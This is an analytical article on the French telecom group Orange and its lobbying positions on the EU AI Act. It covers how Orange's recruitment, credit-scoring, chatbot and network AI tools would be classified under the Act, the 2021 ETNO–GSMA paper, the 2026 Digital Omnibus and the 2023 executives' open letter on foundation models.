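# Orange's positions on the EU AI Act, 2021–2024

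## Orange, the AI Act and the documents that record its views

Orange is a French telecommunications group, formerly the state operator France Télécom. It sells mobile, fixed-line and internet service to households. Under the Orange Business brand, it sells networks, cloud hosting, cybersecurity and AI tools to companies. Orange's *Publication of the 2025 Universal Registration Document* (2026) gives revenue of €40.4 billion for 2025 and 340 million customers in 26 countries, nearly 180 million of them in Africa and the Middle East. The group had 124,100 employees in September 2025, 68,000 of them in France, according to a press release from École polytechnique (2025), one of its research partners.

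Orange says on its website that it joined the European Union's Transparency Register in 2009. It is also on the French register of lobbyists, which the Haute Autorité pour la Transparence de la Vie Publique (HATVP) keeps under an anti-corruption law known as Sapin 2. Orange says that it meets officials of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council in Brussels, that it also works through associations, and that AI regulation is one of its subjects. A register entry shows that a company lobbies and roughly on which subjects, but not what wording it wanted in particular articles, which has to be found in the documents that record its views.

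### How the Act works

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It takes a risk-based approach, with heavier legal duties for uses of AI that could do more harm. The adopted text, of which AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) is an unofficial copy, sorts uses into four groups and sets separate rules for general-purpose models.

Article 5 bans a short list of practices outright, including social scoring. It also bans software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. This second ban is closer to a telecom operator's business, since it covers, for example, software that infers emotions from the voices of call-centre staff.

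Most of the Act's paperwork applies to high-risk systems. *High-risk AI systems*, by the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes two ways a system can become high-risk. The first is that the AI is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU law already requires an outside body to check that product. The second is that the system falls within one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, which include employment, critical infrastructure and access to essential services, and serves a purpose that the annex names. Articles 9 to 15 require high-risk systems to have risk management, controls on training data, technical documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and cybersecurity.

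Under Article 6(3), a system listed in Annex III is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk and only does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for an assessment that a person will make. The Slovenian regulator AKOS points out that a listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk. Profiling, a term from data-protection law, means automated processing that evaluates a person's characteristics, such as work performance or financial situation.

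Article 50 imposes transparency duties on certain systems, whether or not they are high-risk. For example, people must know when they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. Any other use of AI, such as a spam filter, carries almost no duties under the Act beyond a general one in Article 4 to train the staff who work with it.

The rules in Articles 51 to 55 apply to general-purpose AI models regardless of how they are used. A model's provider, meaning whoever puts it on the market, must document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model poses "systemic risk" under the Act if it has high-impact capabilities, and it is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious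 incidents. These articles developed from the rules on foundation models that Parliament included in its 2023 position.

The AI Act caps fines at 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice and 3% for most other breaches. On Orange's 2025 revenue, those caps would be about €2.8 billion and €1.2 billion.

### Providers and deployers

A company's duties under the AI Act depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. The 2021 proposal called deployers "users".

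For high-risk systems, the provider has more obligations than the deployer. The provider must meet the design requirements, run a quality-management system, carry out the conformity assessment and register the system. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs and tell people when AI is used to make, or help make, decisions about them.

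If Orange builds a tool and its own staff use it, Orange is both provider and deployer, because "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. Under Article 25, a deployer also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. Orange runs applications in ten countries on Google Cloud, but renting out the computing power does not alone make Google their provider.

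A company that builds some of its AI and buys the rest has an interest in the rules for both builders and buyers, and in how much suppliers must tell their customers.

### From proposal to law

The Act took a little over three years. The dates from the Council's position to publication are those of European Sources Online.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
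| 6 December 2022 | The Council, where the member states' governments sit, adopts its position |
| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a political agreement in trilogue, the closed negotiations with the Commission |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the agreed text |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council approves it |
| 12 July 2024 | The Act appears in the Official Journal |
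| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |

The duties in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) were due to apply in stages after it entered into force, with the bans starting in February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025, and most of the rest in August 2026. An amending regulation of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the Annex III duties to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, most of the transparency duties apply, but the high-risk rules do not yet bind anyone.

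### Four uses of AI at Orange

Point 4(a) of Annex III, as reprinted in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers AI for recruiting or selecting people. The Act's examples are targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Orange has at least two tools in this area.

The program that compares CVs with job requirements for Orange's central recruitment team in five countries is clearly high-risk. BlueSoft, its developer, reports in *KnowMe* that postings drew up to 600 CVs, and that the tool handles 400 an hour and cuts the time spent on analysis by 80%. A recruiter makes the final choice, but that would not exempt the tool, because DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* notes that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision. The Article 6(3) exemption probably doesn't apply either, since rating a person's skills from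 a CV looks like profiling.

BlueSoft belongs to Orange's Polish subsidiary, but the Act assigns roles to legal persons, not to corporate groups. BlueSoft appears to be the provider because it offers the tool under its own name, and the Orange company whose recruiters use the tool is the deployer. The tool calls OpenAI's API, so OpenAI is the provider of the underlying model.

The recruitment site orange.jobs is harder to classify. According to Orange's December 2025 *Privacy Policy*, an AI system may analyse a candidate's CV to suggest suitable vacancies. Candidates can search without it, and Orange commits to assessing every application as if no AI had been involved. Orange could argue that the tool selects nobody, but this argument looks weak because the European Commission's *Employment*, a help page with worked examples, puts automated job matching and ranking in scope. In another example,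 the Commission denies the Article 6(3) exceptions to a system that affects which candidates reach employers and which vacancies jobseekers see. Orange's tool fits only the second part of that description, so some doubt remains. The policy does not name the tool's maker. If Orange built it, or had it built and runs it under its own name, Orange is both provider and deployer.

De Bodinat and Gérardin (2025) write in *AI Act*, an article on the law's effects in sensitive sectors, that Orange uses AI to process more than two million applications a year. Their two references for Orange are company pages about gender equality in technical jobs and about auditing algorithms, neither an obvious source for a recruitment count. No known statement by Orange confirms the figure. Orange hired 7,325 people in 2024, according to its *Opportunities around the world*, so two million applications would mean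 about 273 per hire. The ratio falls to about 185 if the 7,325 excludes the roughly 2,000 apprentices and 1,500 interns Orange takes on in France each year. That is high but possible for a company where one posting can attract 600 CVs. The figure is best treated as unconfirmed, but the classification does not depend on it, because Annex III classifies systems by their purpose, not their volume.

**Credit scoring.** Point 5(b) of Annex III covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, except those that detect financial fraud. This is relevant to telecoms operators as well as banks, because recital 58 lists telecommunication services among the essential services that a person with a bad score may be denied. A model that decides whether a customer may have a phone contract, or pay for a handset in instalments, could therefore be high-risk. A model that scores business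 customers would not be, provided they are companies and not sole traders.

The evidence that Orange does this is indirect. Orange's *Protecting people in the age of AI* reports that the group's internal ethics council studied credit scoring in 2023 and shared its findings with the entities that use such systems. It does not name those entities or give their locations. Location matters because a subsidiary that scores African customers in Africa may be outside the Act. Article 2 covers companies established in the EU, systems put on the EU market and systems whose output is used in the EU.

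Orange would be a deployer if it bought the credit-scoring system from a specialist, and both provider and deployer if it built its own. In either case, Article 27 would require it to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first use. Most private companies do not have this duty for their other high-risk systems.

*AI*, an article Bruno Zerbib wrote as head of Orange's innovation division, includes chatbots among the uses that the company has deployed or is testing. An ordinary customer chatbot is not high-risk under the AI Act. Article 50(1) requires the provider to design it so that people learn they are dealing with a machine, unless that is already obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" (ai-act-law.eu, *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*). If the chatbot generates its text, Article 50(2) also requires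 the provider to mark the output in a machine-readable way. For systems already on the market in August 2026, the deadline for this marking was 2 December 2026.

Both duties fall on the provider. Orange is the provider if it commissions a chatbot and launches it under the Orange name, even if the chatbot runs on another company's language model. It is only a deployer if it uses a supplier's finished and branded product. Extra functions can change the classification. A chatbot that also assessed a customer's creditworthiness would fall under point 5(b), and one that read emotions from the customer's voice would fall under point 1(c), on emotion recognition.

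Whether an AI tool counts as high-risk varies most from one tool to the next in network management. Point 2 of Annex III covers AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, which includes public telecom networks. Recital 55 describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or the health and safety of people and property, and it excludes components that serve only cybersecurity.

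Most of the network uses that Zerbib lists seem to fall outside. Choosing antenna sites, forecasting capacity and summarising repair tickets make a network cheaper or better, and a tool against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic, is cybersecurity. Predictive maintenance is less certain, because its classification depends on what happens when a prediction is wrong. The most likely candidate is a system that listens for activity around submarine cables, because its whole purpose is to protect the physical integrity of infrastructure.

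The 2026 amendment moved this line somewhat in the operators' favour. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation. Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, and a regulator could argue that this includes systems in a network that carries emergency calls. Orange is the deployer of the systems it buys from equipment makers, and both provider and deployer of those its own engineers build for its network.

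All these answers are provisional. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for consultation, could change. Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already in service when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly or they are meant for public authorities. If Orange installed a recruitment tool in 2025 and did not significantly change its design, the tool could stay exempt for years.

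### Three kinds of document

Orange had practical reasons to care how the Act defined high-risk uses and divided duties between suppliers and their customers. Its requests are harder to establish because the surviving documents record the views of different parties.

The main document for 2021 is a paper from the telecom operators' trade associations. Its positions were negotiated among members, so it is good evidence of what the operators could agree to ask for, and Orange, as a member, had a chance to shape it. But a member may have wanted more or less than the text requests, and may have given way on one point to win another, so no single sentence can safely be read as Orange's own position.

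In June 2023 Orange's chief executive signed an open letter about foundation models. Her signature is more personal than membership, since she could have declined to sign, and it shows that she agreed with the letter's general demand. However, others may have drafted the text, and people who sign open letters seldom agree with every line, so the letter is not enough to establish Orange's view on a specific detail.

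Orange's own publications, such as its ethics charter and its executives' articles, don't have this attribution problem. But Orange writes them for customers, investors, recruits and officials, and a company addressing those readers tends to stress its principles and leave its objections for meetings. The absence of complaints about compliance costs in a charter is therefore poor evidence that Orange had no such complaints.

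## Consultation responses and the telecom associations' 2021 paper

The Commission took comments on its proposed AI Act until 6 August 2021, according to *EU proposed Artificial Intelligence Act*, a page by the British data-protection regulator, the ICO, about its own reply. No reply from Orange in its own name has been found.

Orange did publish papers on other digital laws in this period. In its May 2020 reply to a consultation on the EU's data strategy, Orange (2020) encouraged the Commission to keep its "light touch regulatory approach". Orange wanted companies to share data under voluntary contracts, with compulsory access only where the market had failed and competition law could not solve the problem. It also wanted relief from parts of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. For example, it said that a duty to erase data after a year stops analysts from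 comparing one year with another. Orange did support some public intervention, including EU spending on shared data infrastructure, and it asked the Commission to promote local alternatives to the big non-European cloud services.

In April 2021, the month the AI Act was proposed, Orange (2021) commented on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on illegal content and online platforms. Orange argued that platforms that spread illegal content to the public should bear the main duty to remove it, since a network operator neither knows nor controls what it transmits. It also wanted lighter duties for cloud hosts, and twelve months to prepare instead of three.

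The telecom associations later made similar arguments about AI, asking for more time and for duties to fall on the company best placed to meet them. But Orange did not discuss the AI Act in its two papers, and its preference for light rules on data sharing does not establish what it thought about high-risk AI.

### The ETNO–GSMA paper

The *ETNO-GSMA position paper on European Commission proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* contains the operators' detailed comments on the Act. ETNO is the association of Europe's large telecom operators, and the GSMA represents mobile operators worldwide. The GSMA's web page for the paper is dated 14 November 2021, three months after the consultation closed, so the associations may not have sent this text to the Commission by the deadline.

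The paper does not list the associations' members or record who asked for what, so Orange is linked to it only by its membership of the associations. One passage, like Orange's 2020 data paper, predicts that 5G will help digitise "services and industrial processes" and that connected devices will supply data for AI in Europe. Orange and the associations probably drew on the same lobbying language. The passage is about the industry's growth prospects, so it does not show who wanted which changes to the law.

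ETNO and the GSMA supported the risk-based approach. They liked the Commission's decision to regulate uses of AI instead of the technology itself, and preferred its list of high-risk uses to an earlier idea to treat whole sectors as high-risk. Most of their objections were about the scope of the rules and the amount of paperwork they required.

The associations objected to the proposal's definition of AI, which relied partly on an annex of techniques. These included statistical methods and Bayesian estimation, a standard way of updating an estimate as new data arrive. The associations argued that ordinary data processing uses the same methods, so the law could cover nearly all software and burden developers whose products are not really AI. They wanted statistical methods to count only where a system uses them to extract decisions from data automatically. ETNO had made a similar complaint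 in June 2020 about the definition in the Commission's White Paper on AI, the discussion document that preceded the proposal.

The Commission also wanted the power to update the annex through delegated acts, which it adopts itself, subject to a veto by Parliament or Council. The associations feared that companies could not plan if the law's scope kept growing. For this annex and Annex III, they asked for a published timetable of changes, public consultation before each change and regular talks with industry.

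Under the proposal, every system that matched an entry in Annex III was high-risk. The associations thought this too rigid and gave the example of two human-resources chatbots, one that only gives information to potential applicants and one that decides on its own whom to recruit. The example is fair because the proposal's entry on recruitment mentioned "advertising vacancies", which a chatbot that describes open jobs arguably does. The proposal already required the Commission to weigh a system's purpose and possible harm before adding uses to the annex. The associations wanted the same test applied to individual systems within a listed area.

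The telecom associations suggested looking at what the system decides, which methods it uses and how transparent it is. Software that chooses which customer-service agent should take an inquiry, for instance, makes an autonomous decision that hardly threatens anyone's rights. The suggestion about methods is harder to defend. The associations wrote that self-learning systems could be riskier than predictive statistics, but a simple statistical formula can turn down a loan applicant as unfairly as a neural network can. They had also just praised the Commission for regulating uses rather than technology.

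The associations said the duties for high-risk systems could be "costly and excessive", but did not estimate the cost. They singled out keeping technical documentation for ten years, defining the risks that remain after safeguards, and storing logs. They also worried that trade secrets could leak from regulators' offices, and wanted authorities to request proof of compliance only when they had grounds for concern. Companies already had procedures for managing risk under the GDPR, so the associations proposed extending those to AI instead of creating a separate system.

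The proposal required training data to be "free of errors and complete". The associations replied that nobody can establish that a data set has no errors, and that it is unclear when one is complete. They also said that companies cannot always keep all their training data, because there is too much of it. They wanted a time limit for keeping it, based on how often a company retrains the system.

The associations asked for some stricter rules, which would benefit operators as buyers of AI. They wanted developers to document every stage of data processing and to state the source of any pre-trained model. They also wanted the cybersecurity article to cover attacks that extract training data from a system. The adopted Article 15 includes "confidentiality attacks", which the proposal did not mention.

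**Sandboxes and enforcement.** A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test an AI system under a regulator's supervision. The proposal set rules for sandboxes but did not require countries to open them, and the associations wanted that requirement added. They also feared that national authorities would assess the same risk differently, which matters to a group that operates in several member states. To prevent this, they proposed issuing guidance three years before the law took effect, which was unrealistic because the whole Act took little more than three years to pass.

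### The case against a context test

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-society groups, submitted its response three days before the deadline. EDRi (2021) thought the proposal was too weak. It objected that the Commission had left uses of AI largely unregulated, except for the most narrowly defined unacceptable ones, had placed too few duties on the organisations that use AI, and had given people harmed by it no means of redress. The operators wanted limits on changes to Annex III, whereas EDRi wanted the Commission to be able to add entire new areas to it.

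EDRi accepted that context matters. It wanted organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on human rights before putting it into use, which requires considering the context. Under the operators' plan, a finding that the context made the risk low would take the system out of the high-risk category, whereas EDRi would have kept it there and placed more obligations on its user.

In practice, the company that sells an AI system is the first to apply a context test, and it saves money if it finds the risk to be low. But a list without exceptions makes companies spend money on harmless tools and may discourage them from using AI. The associations predicted such "chilling effects" but did not describe any project that an operator had dropped or expected to drop.

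The legislators adopted parts of both sides' positions. Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that a listed system is not high-risk, but the 2024 text required the provider to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The chatbot that informs would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, while the one that decides would not. Article 27 requires the kind of assessment that EDRi wanted, but only from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. The Commission can add uses to Annex III within the existing areas but cannot add a new area by itself.

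### The requests beside the adopted text

The table compares the associations' main requests with the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), before the 2026 amendments.

| Request | Adopted text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower definition of AI | Article 3(1) has no list of techniques. It covers systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs | Met |
| High-risk status to depend on context | Article 6(3) exempts listed systems without significant risk, but never those that profile people | Partly met |
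| Limits on changing the annexes | The annex of techniques is gone. Article 7 keeps delegated acts for Annex III, without the procedure the associations wanted | Partly met |
| Lighter technical documentation | Article 18 keeps the ten-year period | Refused |
| Lighter duties on logs | Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep logs for at least six months | Refused |
| Time limit for keeping training data | No article sets one. Article 74 gives authorities access to the data where their work requires it | Refused |
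| Requests from authorities only on founded concerns | Article 21 requires a "reasoned request" | Partly met |
| Reuse of GDPR risk management | Article 9(10) lets providers combine AI risk management with procedures under other EU laws, but they must still cover everything in Article 9 | Partly met |
| Realistic data-quality rules | Article 10(3) asks for error-free and complete data "to the best extent possible" | Met |
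| Mandatory sandboxes | Article 57 requires every member state to have at least one, alone or jointly | Met |
| Guidance three years ahead | Article 6(5) set a deadline for guidelines on high-risk systems only six months before the rules were due to apply | Refused |
| Clearer rules, given the high fines | Article 99 lowers the cap for most breaches from 4% of turnover to 3%, but raises it for banned practices from 6% to 7% | Partly met |

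The associations were most successful when they objected to wording that no company could comply with, and least successful when they asked to keep fewer records. The result on fines was better for operators than it appears from the 7% maximum. The proposal put breaches of the data-quality article in its highest band of fines, together with banned practices, but the adopted Act moved them to the 3% band. On Orange's 2025 revenue, the maximum fine for such a breach would have been about €2.4 billion under the proposal, twice the cap in the Act.

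A match in the table does not show that ETNO and the GSMA caused the change, because governments, members of Parliament and other industries also wanted changes to many of the same articles. The definition of an AI system has another obvious source, since it closely follows the OECD's and recital 12 calls for alignment with the work of international organisations.

### Telecom networks and the 2023 reply to BEREC

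The 2021 paper did not discuss whether AI in telecom networks should be classified as high-risk. There was little reason to, because the critical infrastructure entry in the proposal's high-risk list covered road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, but not digital networks. The Council added critical digital infrastructure in its December 2022 position.

Two months later the associations responded to a draft report on AI in telecoms by BEREC, the body that brings together Europe's telecom regulators. The report described six uses of AI, and GSMA and ETNO (2023) said that all were of a "fundamentally low risk nature". They argued that most of these uses optimise network performance and do not make or influence decisions that could endanger people's rights or safety. They added that staff often supervise the tools and that telecom law already regulates network security, and concluded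 that AI in networks should not generally be classed as high-risk.

This is a reasonable account of tools such as capacity planning, but not of everything an operator does with AI. BEREC's six cases are specific to telecoms, so the reply does not support treating recruitment or credit scoring as low-risk.

The associations also argued that operators often have no active role, because the AI comes embedded in vendors' equipment. That may be a good reason to place duties on the vendor, but it does not make the system safer. Elsewhere in the reply, GSMA and ETNO themselves warned that vendors push updates on their own schedule, so an operator cannot always test a system before it goes live. They also warned that an operator cannot properly assess the risk unless the vendor is willing to explain how the model works.

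These two positions are in tension. Article 13 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to tell deployers about its capabilities, limits and known risks. If a network tool is not high-risk, the operator avoids the compliance costs but has no right to that information under Article 13, and must negotiate for it in the contract. The associations evidently thought avoiding the costs mattered more.

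The telecom associations got part of what they wanted, because the adopted Act kept critical digital infrastructure in Annex III but limited the entry to safety components.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In 2021 the associations warned that there were no agreed benchmarks for checking whether a high-risk system complied, and asked for a transition period in case standards came late. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for harmonised standards, technical specifications that give a company a presumption of compliance if it follows them. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to Tristan Marcelin (2026) of the European Parliament's research service, in *AI Act – Implementation timeline*. By late October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

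In an October 2025 paper on the Commission's plans to simplify digital law, Connect Europe (formerly ETNO) and the GSMA (2025) asked for a one-year delay to the high-risk rules and a narrower definition of "safety component". They wanted the definition to exclude components that prevent only indirect damage, non-physical harm such as an infringement of rights, or damage caused by third parties. They also wanted the law to recognise training AI on personal data as a "legitimate interest" under the GDPR, which would let companies do it without asking each person for consent, though people would keep their right to object.

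The Commission then proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would amend the AI Act and give companies six months to comply with the Annex III rules once the standards were ready. In December, Connect Europe and the GSMA called this too short and asked for a full year after the standards and guidelines were ready. They also proposed August 2028 as a common date for Annex III systems and for AI in regulated products. They welcomed the Commission's plan to stop requiring registration of systems that a provider considers exempt from the high-risk rules. Registration is one of the few ways outsiders can find out that a company has used the exemption, so here too the operators' position was far from that of EDRi, which wanted more systems in the database.

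The associations asked most urgently for speed, because the original Annex III rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. According to the European Union (2026) text, Parliament approved the amending law on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

The sixteen-month delay for Annex III systems was longer than the operators had asked for in October 2025. But AI in regulated products kept a separate, later date, so the operators did not get the common date they had wanted in December. They also did not get a guaranteed year with the standards, which would have required the standards to be ready by 2 December 2026. The changes to Article 6 on performance optimisation and similar functions move partway towards the narrower concept of a safety component.

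When it approved the law, the European Parliament said the Act's main provisions and risk-based approach would stay. Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk AI, sees this as the problem. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels has only given itself more time. The law simplifies documentation only for small and medium-sized enterprises and "small mid-cap" companies, as the Future of Life Institute notes, and Orange is far too large to benefit.

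## The June 2023 open letter on foundation models

On 30 June 2023, sixteen days after the European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act, a group of business leaders published an open letter asking the EU to revise the law. The letter, *Artificial Intelligence*, has 163 signatories, including Orange's chief executive, Christel Heydemann. Most of the others ran, chaired or had founded companies, and a few were academics. According to the German news outlet Table.Media, Handelsblatt and the Financial Times published the text first.

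In Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, Bram Vranken, a campaigner at the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, names three initiators of the letter: Cédric O, a former French digital minister; René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus; and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a venture capitalist. Inetum's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a media alert about its own chief executive's signature, also describes the letter as led by O. Vranken adds that O ran EU relations for Mistral AI, a French developer of foundation models that opened a Brussels lobbying office that summer. The list of signatories identifies O only as a former minister and includes Mistral's three founders. Some of the people behind the letter therefore had a direct stake in the rules it criticised. No known document shows that Heydemann helped write the letter.

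Several other telecom leaders signed: Timotheus Höttges of Deutsche Telekom, Arthur Dreyfuss of Altice France, Ralph Dommermuth of the German group United Internet, and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the mast company Cellnex. The chief executives of Telefónica, Vodafone and Telecom Italia did not, so the letter, unlike the 2021 ETNO–GSMA paper, was not a joint position of Europe's large operators.

General news coverage paid little attention to telecoms. Reuters' *Draft EU artificial intelligence rules could hurt Europe* (2023) counted more than 160 executives and mentioned Renault and Meta, while AP's *Executives urge Europe to rethink its world-leading AI rules* (2023) counted more than 150 and mentioned Airbus, Renault and Heineken. The trade press gave the operators more attention. Silicon Republic named the heads of Orange and Deutsche Telekom first, and TelecomTV ran the headline *DT and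 Orange join protest against Europe's planned AI rules*. TelecomTV quoted the letter at length but had no comment from Heydemann, so her reasons for signing can only be inferred from the letter.

### The duties in Article 28b

The signatories objected mainly to Article 28b, which Parliament had added to the Commission's proposal. The article would have applied to every foundation model, whether the provider sold it alone, built it into a product or released it under an open-source licence. Parliament adopted the whole text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Knowledge Ecology International's *New EU AI legislation*.

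The official version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, required a provider to do the following before releasing a model:

- identify and reduce the harm that the model could foreseeably do to people's health, safety and rights, to the environment, and to democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained
- check its data sources for suitability and bias
- test the model throughout development, with independent experts involved in evaluating it, so that its performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity were adequate
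- limit energy use and waste
- write documentation and instructions for the companies that would build on the model
- run a quality-management system and register the model in an EU database

The provider also had to keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years. Makers of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, also had to tell people they were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

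The letter accurately described these rules as applying "regardless of their use cases". Telecom operators already had a reason to dislike such rules, since their associations had praised the Commission in 2021 for regulating uses instead of technology. But Parliament did not treat foundation models as high-risk systems, and recital 60g of its text said so explicitly. The German AI Association, whose chief executive and chairman both signed the letter, had complained that Parliament was placing the models under general suspicion as if they were high-risk. Krempl and Hahn report that complaint in *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm*, written for the technology site heise, and also cite Time magazine's finding that OpenAI had already lobbied successfully to soften parts of the law.

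### From compliance costs to a productivity gap

The signatories argued that companies developing and using foundation models would face disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks. They predicted that innovative companies would then move abroad, investors would take their money out of European AI, and Europe would fall behind the United States in productivity. They gave no figures, examples or references for these claims.

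Later evidence weakens the letter's objection about costs. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b as a share of the total investment in a model. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, the law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) reports the result as roughly 1% of development costs for models trained with about 10²⁴ operations, a group in which he places ChatGPT and Bard. The share could be higher for a small model, because some of the paperwork costs much the same whatever the model's size. Georg Ringe, a corporate law professor, made a similar point in Shin's (2023) Fortune article, *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a 'critical productivity gap'*, saying that companies like Google have enough lawyers to cope and that start-ups would carry the burden. On that view, the objection about costs applies much more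 to Mistral than to Orange.

DigitalEurope's later *Joint statement* (2023) says that putting a single AI product on the market could cost a company with 50 employees well over €300,000. The figure comes from the study behind the Commission's original proposal, which did not contain Article 28b, so it does not include the cost of complying with that article.

The word "disproportionate" is also a problem. The signatories presumably meant that the costs were disproportionate to the risks that the rules would reduce, but they also wrote that "we know very little about the real risks". If that was true, they could not know that the costs were too high. Ignorance of the risks is a better argument for rules that can change quickly, which the signatories also requested. They did not explain which liability claims they feared or which law would create them.

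The prediction that companies would leave had some basis. Mukherjee (2023) reported for Reuters that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had threatened in May to withdraw ChatGPT from Europe if the law proved too hard to follow, and then dropped the threat. However, the AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A developer that moved from Paris to San Francisco would escape Article 28b only by giving up its European customers. Investors might still prefer companies that sell mainly in America, so the rules could have cost European developers some capital, but the amount can't be judged from the letter.

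In the last step, the signatories confuse making models with using them. European companies can become more productive with an American model, as they did with imported computer chips, which the signatories themselves used as a comparison. A productivity gap would open if the rules kept good models out of Europe or made them much more expensive. If the rules did neither, Europe would lose control and a share of the profits rather than productivity. The signatories' warning about "technological sovereignty" is more convincing, and it fits Orange's 2020 request for European alternatives in cloud services.

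### Safety testing without fixed rules

The signatories wanted the law to regulate generative AI through broad principles. A dedicated EU-level body of experts would apply these principles and adjust the details as the technology and its risks changed. The signatories also wanted a common framework with the United States, to create a "legally binding level playing field".

In the English text, a duty of care in developing models, standard labelling of AI-generated content and safety testing before release are "requirements that must be enforced". The next paragraph describes anchoring the regulation of generative AI in law as bureaucratic and ineffective. Taken literally, these two statements conflict, because an authority cannot make an unwilling company run safety tests without the legal power to require them.

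They can be reconciled if the law contains the duty to test and the expert body chooses and revises the tests, which is probably what most signatories had in mind. TNW's *European companies hate the EU's new AI rules* (2023) interpreted the letter as an endorsement of mandatory testing, whereas Krempl and Hahn took it to mean that industry self-regulation was enough. The letter does not mention self-regulation, and its request for a regulatory body counts against their reading.

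The German version, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), is more ambiguous. It has the same signatories, but its wording is that these matters must be examined ("geprüft werden"), and it lists transparency in development where the English version lists a duty of care. We don't know which version Heydemann read. Her signature is fair evidence that she accepted some regulation of generative AI, but it can't establish that she wanted compulsory safety tests.

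If the letter is read as a request for flexible but binding rules, it was closer to Article 28b than its tone implies. Parliament's text required "appropriate" levels of safety and performance, judged by the state of the art, and left much of the detail to technical standards and benchmarks. It also let companies experiment with how they set up their quality-management systems. The remaining disagreement was over how many duties the law should list and whether they should cover every model.

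Dragoș Tudorache, who led Parliament's work on the Act with Brando Benifei, made part of this argument within hours. He told Reuters that the letter's suggestions were already in the draft. He was also convinced that the signatories had "not carefully read the text" and had reacted to a few people with a vested interest. O's work for Mistral is some evidence that the organisers had such an interest, but it isn't evidence of Heydemann's motives. Tudorache also understated the draft's requirements. Krempl and Hahn quote him as saying that its light regime required transparency and "nothing else", but Article 28b also required risk reduction, testing and data checks.

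### Responsibility for a model's faults

A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually cannot see the training data or change how the model was made. If the model is biased or insecure, the company may discover the fault only after its customers do. Recital 60g of Parliament's text cited this lack of control, and the resulting imbalance of power, as a reason to put duties on the model's provider.

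Francine Bennett, then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made the same argument in reply to the letter. She told Fortune that without the rules, the full burden of compliance would fall on the developers and deployers of AI products, which was more likely to stifle innovation. Hacker makes the economic argument that the law should place a duty on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and fixing a model once costs less than fixing the many products built on it.

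The argument has limits because a model's maker cannot foresee every use, and a fault that is harmless in a tool for drafting emails may be serious in one that sorts job applications. Duties on model makers can give the companies that choose the uses better information and fewer defects to deal with, but they cannot replace those companies' own duties.

Orange is mostly a buyer of foundation models. The CV-screening tool of its subsidiary BlueSoft, for instance, uses an OpenAI model through an API. For models supplied this way, recital 60f called for the maker to keep cooperating with the companies that build on the model for as long as the service ran, unless it gave them enough information to comply alone. Article 28b would also have required the kind of documentation that the telecom associations had requested from developers in 2021. On these points, the letter Heydemann signed opposed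 rules that would have helped her company.

There are several possible explanations, though no known statement by Orange or Heydemann gives any of them. Orange might have expected suppliers to pass on their costs or to withhold models from Europe. It might have cared more about having European suppliers, or have trusted its bargaining power to get the information by contract. Article 28b could also have applied to Orange directly, because it extended the extra duties for generative AI to companies that "specialise" a foundation model into a generative system. An operator that adapted a bought model into a customer chatbot might have had to publish a summary of copyrighted training data, some of which it had never seen.

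Hacker signed the June letter, but in December he called self-regulation of foundation models "inefficient and dangerous" and criticised the final deal as too weak. Either he changed his mind or he never understood the letter as a rejection of binding rules, so a signature alone does not show that a signatory opposed them.

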